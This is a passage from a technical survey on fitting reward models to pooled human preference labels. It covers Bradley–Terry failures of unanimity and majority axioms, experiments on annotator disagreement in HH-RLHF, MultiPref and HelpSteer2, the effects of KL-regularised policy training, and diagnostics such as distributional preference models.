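No linear reward could have respected everyone's preferences in the example, so the result could be due to the choice of features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* rules out this explanation by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear function of the same known features, though the slopes can differ between annotators. Every annotator ranks all the options, without ties, so every pair counts equally. At least one linear reward then respects all unanimous preferences, because any annotator's function does.

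Whenever an annotator prefers a to b, the fitting rule adds a loss ℓ(s(b) − s(a)), and it chooses the slopes that minimize the total loss. By Theorem 3.1, such a rule can contradict both a unanimous preference and a consistent majority order if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. This covers the Bradley–Terry loss and the exponential and hinge losses used to train classifiers. The theorem shows that the failure occurs for some population, but not how often it occurs.

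The counterexample has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Let 60% of people value the two equally, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted slopes are 0.27 for detail and 0 for warmth, since detail alone reproduces the win totals. Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of R has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer the copy to R, the 60% because the gain in warmth outweighs the loss of detail, and the 40% because it has less detail. But the copies differ so little from the originals that adding them barely changes the slopes. The warmth slope stays near 0, so the copy's lower detail puts its score about 0.002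 below R's.

The wrong gap is so small here that a developer would hardly notice it, but it matters that the unanimous preference had so little influence on the slopes. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof uses an incorrect parameter vector, but that correcting the vector establishes the theorem.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how large the slopes can be. If all annotators had the same linear ranking, the fit could keep increasing its slopes in the direction of that ranking, and it would order every pair correctly. When annotators disagree, large slopes cause large losses on the disputed pairs, so the slopes have to stay moderate. The fit then chooses slopes that mainly suit pairs that are common or far apart in feature space. An explicit limit on the size of the slopes has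 the same effect, and Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which it reverses a preference even with a single annotator.

### Repairs that keep the linear reward

Fitting the reward model to majority labels instead of individual votes makes it follow the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce that order. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity. The proof uses nine options, one of which beats each of the others by majority but cannot come first under any linear reward. The rule must therefore rank another option above this majority winner, and whichever option it picks, there is a population with the same majorities in which everyone ranks that option below the majority winner.

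The paper's proposed fix is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. This rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority comparisons, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It follows the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce that order. In the detail and warmth example, it returns the ranking of the 60%, which places the copy of R above R.

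The rule doesn't require complete rankings, but it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair. A developer would have to estimate these from samples, which is hard when each pair has one label. The rule also relies on the assumption about annotators' tastes. In the example with page lengths, no linear ranking respects all the unanimous preferences, so the rule cannot produce a ranking.

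Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each option's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. For the three page lengths, a total barely larger than the required margin between scores is enough. But a response that wasn't in the data has no correction, so only the linear part can score it. They therefore also propose a second method, which penalises the linear part's mistakes.

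### Richer families

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible doesn't remove the problem if that flexibility is fixed in advance. For polynomials of any given degree, there is a population of three annotators with linear tastes for which the fitted reward reverses a preference all three share. The same holds for ReLU neural networks with one hidden layer of any given width of at least two, under a suitable finite bound on the parameters. Their theorems assume a loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

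The polynomial proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 options for degree d. Two annotators care only about the first feature and the third only about the second. Hollender and Kraiczy place the options so that the two sides agree on just one pair. They first put both members of that pair at the same point. They arrange the other options so that the best possible scores lie on a plane that slopes down as either feature increases, and include enough options that no other polynomial of degree d fits as well. Then they slightly increase both features of one member of the pair. All three annotators now prefer that option to the other member, but it gets the lower score because the fitted surface is still close to the plane.

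The proof uses more options as the polynomial family becomes more flexible, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. But if the set of options is fixed at m distinct options, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can give them any scores, which is equivalent to the free-score case.

Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, when rewards and tastes are linear, the fit respects unanimity if the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The proof assumes that at least two annotators have different tastes, and the guarantee extends to directions that nobody compared. Developers can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly may require reweighting or new comparisons, and would be difficult with the thousands of features in a language model. Without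 equal lengths, uniform directions do not guarantee that the fit respects unanimity, and even with both, the fit can contradict a majority.

#### How often does unanimity matter?

When there are many annotators, they rarely all prefer the same response in a pair. Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom as a minimum standard, which every standard voting rule meets when it can rank the options freely. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If the axiom fails in that case, one response could be better than another on all three principles and still get a lower reward.

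### Large neural reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Even a proof would show only that bad cases exist.

Large networks may also come close to the free-score case. Suppose some combination of small parameter changes raises one response's score and leaves all other scores unchanged. Adding up the first-order conditions in the same combination shows that this response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. If such a combination exists for every response, the win-total condition holds for all of them. A network with billions of parameters plausibly comes close to this for a prompt whose responses many people have compared many times. Nobody has proved this for the reward models that developers train, and training may stop before the first-order conditions hold.

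A typical response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, each pair would be fitted separately, and the winner's score would rise without limit while the loser's fell, whatever the rest of the population thought. One person's label can't show how people divide, so any information about disagreement has to come from other pairs that the network represents similarly.

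When a reward model scores options by their features, the same labels can produce different scores depending on how the network generalises. Suppose a thousand prompts each have one concise and one thorough response, one random person labels each pair, and 60% of people prefer concise answers. If the network's features capture conciseness and nothing else distinguishes the responses, the fit pools the thousand labels and gives concise answers a lead of 0.41, the log-odds of 60%. If the features don't capture conciseness, the labels look like noise and the lead is close to zero.

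*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that a neural network's predictions approach the true choice probabilities as comparisons accumulate, even when each response is compared only once. But the proof assumes that the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a sufficiently smooth true reward function, so it doesn't cover a population whose choice probabilities no set of scores can match.

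A reward model's scores can depend on what its network learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word and recorded each model's score for every possible answer. Of two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assign to such words. In training runs with identical data and settings, the difference recurred and proved durable.

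One-word answers to such a question are probably unlike most of the training comparisons, so the experiment tests the models where generalisation matters most. It doesn't measure whether either model's ranking differs from a Borda order or contradicts a unanimous preference.

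## What can be read from a single reward model trained on mixed labels?

Much of the theory so far assumes unconstrained scores and unlimited data. Reward model developers have neither, so experiments are the best evidence of what happens when their labels conflict.

### One reward model for two aims

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where they knew why the labels disagreed. Annotators had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the criterion as an input, so the criterion is hidden context.

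At first the prompt revealed the aim, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke harmful behaviour and most of the helpfulness prompts were innocent requests. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 used the same aim as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B into three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

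| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the helpfulness labels raised the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher from 3.7% to 25.1%. Chance variation among 187 pairs is only about 3 percentage points, so it can't explain the increase. Pooling labels with different aims can therefore produce a reward model that favours harmful responses much more often than one trained for harmlessness alone.

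Siththaranjan and colleagues connect the result to the Borda count, since a harmful response that is very helpful can win many comparisons. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from others. Averaging the scores of the two single-aim models might also give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. The researchers didn't measure how often people would choose each response, so there are no Borda scores to compare with the fitted ones. When a prompt has only two responses, equally weighted Borda scores and a majority vote give the same order.

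The relabelling also made the conflict sharper than in the original HH-RLHF data, where the aim was usually clear from the prompt. The 25.1% is therefore not an estimate for reward models trained on the original data.

### Can the scores separate disagreement from agreement?

Ordinary datasets contain plenty of disagreement without any relabelling. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) examined MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

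The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differing tastes or ambiguous prompts rather than careless labelling.

They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. If a reward model reproduced the population choice probabilities, an evenly divided pair would have a gap near zero, like a pair on which nobody has a preference. A small gap should then help identify contested pairs.

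Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap between the scores of two responses did not identify the pairs that annotators strongly disagreed on. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a contested pair has a smaller gap than a pair without such strong disagreement, so guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on every annotator's label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on majority labels scored similarly, at 0.458 and 0.482.

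The gap between the two responses' scores was somewhat smaller when most annotators called the pair a tie. In MultiPref, the models trained on all labels gave the higher-scored response an average predicted probability of 58% on ties and 67% on agreed preferences. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 63% and 72%. So the models partly distinguished indifference from preference, but they gave similar gaps to pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which annotators agreed.

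One possible reason is that people have strong opinions in both directions about responses that differ greatly in length or format, and a network trained on about ten thousand pairs gives such pairs large score gaps. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Some contested pairs should also have sizeable gaps, since a three-to-one split counts as disagreement, but those gaps should typically be smaller than the ones for pairs on which everyone agrees.

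#### The size of the irreducible error

Shen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at EMNLP in 2025, approach the same problem through the training loss. Their bound on the irreducible error mentioned in the first section is

average loss ≥ 2ρK·V + H.

K is the number of groups, and each group makes up at least a share ρ of the population on every prompt. V measures how much the groups' average choice probabilities vary, and H is an entropy term for the loss that would remain if the predictor were given each labeller's group.

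Suppose two equally large groups choose a over b with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then ρ = 0.5, K = 2 and V = 0.16, so the bound implies that the loss increases by at least 0.32 nats. The actual increase is 0.37 nats with the best single prediction, 50%.

V can be zero even when the groups disagree. The theorem averages each group's probabilities over all the response pairs for a prompt before comparing groups, so disagreements in opposite directions on different pairs can cancel. The theorem also gives no figure for a real dataset, because developers rarely know the groups or their choice probabilities.

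The paper's experiments don't provide that figure either. For two of the three training datasets, the researchers created a separate preference label for each attribute, such as helpfulness or coherence, and dropped the pairs whose labels were all the same. This is suitable for testing whether a mixture of reward models can recover different preferences, but it makes disagreement more common than in ordinary data.

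#### Arena votes in 30 clusters

Disagreement doesn't always change the ranking. In October 2026, Aiyer and Shao tested this with a population based on votes from the Arena leaderboard. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters by similarity and fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores for each cluster. They then selected five language models and used the scores to set how much each model's utility varied between clusters.

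Every simulated comparison was between one of four models and the fifth, Mistral Medium. With a single comparison per context, the simplest method ranks models by their win rate against Mistral Medium, which gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit to the same comparisons. When the clusters had their actual shares of the data, this ranking matched the order of average utility.

Aiyer and Shao also searched for cluster weights that would mislead the method, changing each weight by at most a factor of five and keeping every model's average utility the same. One comparison per context was still enough when the mix was 80% misleading weights and 20% real ones. With 90% misleading weights, the simplest method needed 96 repeated comparisons per context, while the harmonic-number method from the section on shrinking gaps needed four.

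More contexts didn't help the simplest method. With the fully hostile weights and 32 repetitions, it found the correct order in 2.8% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in none with a million. The harmonic method's success rate rose from 60% to almost 100%.

The good result under the real weights partly reflects how the researchers built the population. They set the average utilities themselves, from 0.490 to 0.510, and scaled the differences so that no gap exceeded 1. With gaps this small, choice probabilities are nearly linear in utility, which is the favourable case for a single fit. The 30 clusters also capture differences between tasks, not between users who ask for the same thing.

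### From scores to a trained policy

When developers train a language model on the scores, they adjust its policy π, which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The usual objective, which the section on the Borda count described in words, is to maximise

E[s(x,y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this training and β controls how far the new policy may move away from it. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution:

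π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·e^(β·s(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes (1/β)·[ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)], which is largest when π equals π*. For any two responses, it follows that

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = [π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x)] · e^(β·(s(x,a) − s(x,b))).

Training therefore adds β times the fitted gap to the log-odds of producing a instead of b. Disagreement usually shrinks the gap, so it should also shrink the change in the policy.

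This example uses three prompts, each with two responses that the original model produces equally often. People choose noisily, and the reward model fits each population's choice probability exactly. The last four columns show how often the trained model produces response a.

| Utility gaps in the population | Average gap | Fitted gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
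| Everyone at +1 | 1 | 1.00 | 73% | 99.3% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Half at +3, half at −1 | 1 | 0.45 | 61% | 90.5% | 98.9% | >99.9% |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −3 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 53% | 63% | 74% | 99.5% |

At β = 1, the trained model produces response a exactly as often as people choose it. Larger values of β exaggerate the more popular response's lead. At β = 50, the 53% share in the last row becomes 99.5%, even though a has the lower average utility. This raises each majority member's utility by about 0.5 points and lowers each minority member's by about 1.5, compared with producing each response half the time.

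A developer can't undo the shrinkage by raising β. Restoring the second prompt to 99.3% requires raising β from 5 to about 11, which also moves the last prompt further towards a, from 63% to 76%, although average utility favours b there.

The starting probabilities also matter. If the original model produced *a* only 1% of the time, a fitted gap of 0.45 with β = 10 would raise its share to 48%. The formula gives the optimum over all possible policies, which actual training only approximates.

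Shrinkage makes the policy more cautious on contested prompts only if the reward model has smaller gaps there, and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not. Majority labels weaken the effect further. If developers collect three labels for each comparison on the second prompt and keep the majority's choice, the share of labels favoring a rises from 61% to 66%, and the fitted gap rises from 0.45 to 0.68.

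### Which readings are justified?

#### The sign of a gap

If a scores higher than b, the model predicts that a randomly chosen labeller is more likely to choose a over b. The running example shows that this prediction can be wrong even with unlimited data.

The sign of the score difference reliably gives the Borda order only when the scores are free and competitors are drawn independently. The sign alone therefore doesn't establish that a majority prefers a or that a has the higher average utility. To find out what the majority prefers, a developer can ask a random sample of people about that pair.

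#### The size of a gap

The size of a gap predicts how people's choices will divide, not how much they care.

The size of the gap also depends on how developers prepared the labels. In the experiment on MultiPref, the average predicted probability on agreed preferences was 67% after training on every label and 79% after training on majority labels. Two reward models can therefore give quite different gaps for the same responses judged by the same people.

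*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for applications that need probabilities. The simplest version multiplies all score gaps by one number, chosen to fit new labels. This corrects gaps that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but it can't change their order or correct errors that differ from pair to pair.

#### A gap near zero

A gap near zero may mean that people are indifferent or evenly split, or that the network failed to learn the feature that separates the responses. In the last case, most people could still have a clear preference. A large gap isn't evidence of agreement, because the gaps were poor at identifying contested pairs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

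#### Scores across prompts

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. It doesn't change the ideal policy either, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the normalizer Z(x), and cancels.

The labels therefore can't show that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than one scoring 1 on another. A network scores both, but its starting parameters, its penalties and how it generalises determine the overall level of the scores on each prompt. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" could accept poor responses to one prompt and reject good ones to another. Score gaps between responses to the same prompt are safer to compare across prompts, but only as predicted log-odds of choice.

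#### Held-out accuracy

Accuracy is the share of new labels for which the chosen response has the higher score. When people disagree, no predictor can reach 100% without knowing who gave each label. In the running example, the best possible accuracy with equally weighted pairs is 70%. The Bradley–Terry fit reaches 63%, which may look poor to someone who doesn't know that maximum. It falls short of 70% because it puts b above a.

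Accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps, so it can't show how strongly a policy will respond to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration and the behaviour of the trained model.

Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their study. Without those examples, accuracy will probably be higher than on all the responses people judged.

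### Checks for heterogeneity

#### The product-of-odds test

This test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with many people comparing each pair. It doesn't need the annotators' identities. The test statistic is

T = ln odds(a over b) + ln odds(b over c) − ln odds(a over c),

which is zero under the Bradley–Terry model. With n independent answers per pair, its variance is approximately the sum of 1/(n·p(1 − p)) over the three pairs.

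In the running example, T is 2.2, and about 30 answers per pair give an 80% chance of detecting the failure at the usual 5% significance level. In the noisy version, T is 0.36, and the same chance requires about 800 answers per pair. Reward-model datasets rarely have that many, though developers can combine the results of many triples.

Some divided populations pass the test, such as the dog and cat lovers in the first section. A failed test shows that one set of Bradley–Terry scores can't fit the choices, but it doesn't show why, because a population without different types can also fail. Suppose everyone has the same utilities, but the noise in their choices follows a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If 84% choose a over b and 84% choose b over c, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 96.6% choose a over c, but the true share is 97.7%.

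#### Calibration by pair

A common way to check calibration is to group pairs with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the observed share of choices. This can hide the errors of a single-score fit. In the running example, the model predicts 74% for a over c and 76% for b over c, while the true shares are 60% and 90%. Both averages are 75%, so the group looks calibrated even though each prediction is off by about 14 points.

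Checking a pair by itself takes many labels. If people are evenly split on the pair, the standard error of the estimated share preferring one response is 25 percentage points with four labels and still 5 with a hundred.

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average error over many pairs. Let q be the prediction for a over b and p the true share, and let y₁ and y₂ be the answers of two different random people, with 1 for a and 0 for b. If neither answer was in the training data, then

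E[(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)] = (p − q)².

The average of this product over all pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the predictions. That error is 0.0185 in the running example, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 2,000 pairs.

A poor result may come from too little training or unsuitable features rather than disagreement. A good result doesn't rule out disagreement either.

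#### Residuals by annotator

A residual is the actual answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. If a reward model gives concise responses a 60% chance of being chosen, someone who always chooses them has an average residual of +0.4, and someone who never does has −0.6. Average residuals near zero for everyone would suggest that people have similar tastes about length.

This check needs annotator identities and many labels from each person. In this example, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 labels per person and 22 with five. *PEBS* (2026) notes that pooled training drops the annotator's identity and fits an average rater who may not match any real person. It uses partial pooling, which pulls each annotator's estimate towards the group average. Doing the same in this check would keep a few unusual labels from making someone look like an extreme case.

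The analyst has to choose which features to examine. Averaging residuals over length won't reveal a disagreement about politics. If developers gave different annotators different prompts, a difference between the prompts can look like a difference in taste. The check also misses changes in context within one annotator's work. If an annotator judges half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, their residuals may cancel, so the analyst would need to group them by instruction instead.

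#### Models that output a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of utilities to each response. In the mean-and-variance version, a response has a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(τ(a)² + τ(b)²)).

A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. Both can learn from anonymous pairwise choices.

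In the running example, the extra parameter lets the model nearly match all three pairs. Set τ to 1 for a and to 0.01 for both b and c, and let a's mean be 0.253 above b's and b's mean 0.018 above c's. The model then predicts 60% for a over b, 90% for b over c and 60.7% for a over c. Option a has the highest mean, and its larger τ correctly marks it as the option that divides people.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers use

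r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[τ(a)²]),

where a is a randomly drawn response. A lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation in utility.

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² to the combined data, so they detected the hidden aim without receiving it as input. But their values differ a lot on the same labels, so an r² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. When r² is computed over many prompts, adding a different constant to each prompt's means can also raise it without changing any predicted choice.

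The distributions can also be used to rank responses. Ranked by the mean, the harmful response scored higher in 30.5% of the jailbreak pairs with the first version and 32.1% with the second, slightly more than the 25.1% with the ordinary model. Ranking by the first percentile, the value that utility exceeds 99% of the time, cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with about 66% accuracy on helpfulness in both cases. However, this rule penalises every contested response, so it would also count against one that mentions the Pell Grant.

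Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models work better with richer labels. They compared the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues use with a loss fitted to all the annotators' answers, including ties and the strength of each preference. They also trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
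|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, full labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best AUROC, 0.648, is far too low for reliable detection. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses several annotations per comparison, and adds two reference points, or anchors, to the mean-and-variance model.

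Pairwise choices often leave the variances undetermined. If a prompt has only two responses and people split evenly, equal means fit the data whatever the variances are, so disagreement has to be estimated from other prompts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types requires rankings of three or more responses. Stronger assumptions, such as the linear utilities mentioned in the section on average utility, can relax this requirement, but the dataset must then record which answers came from the same person.
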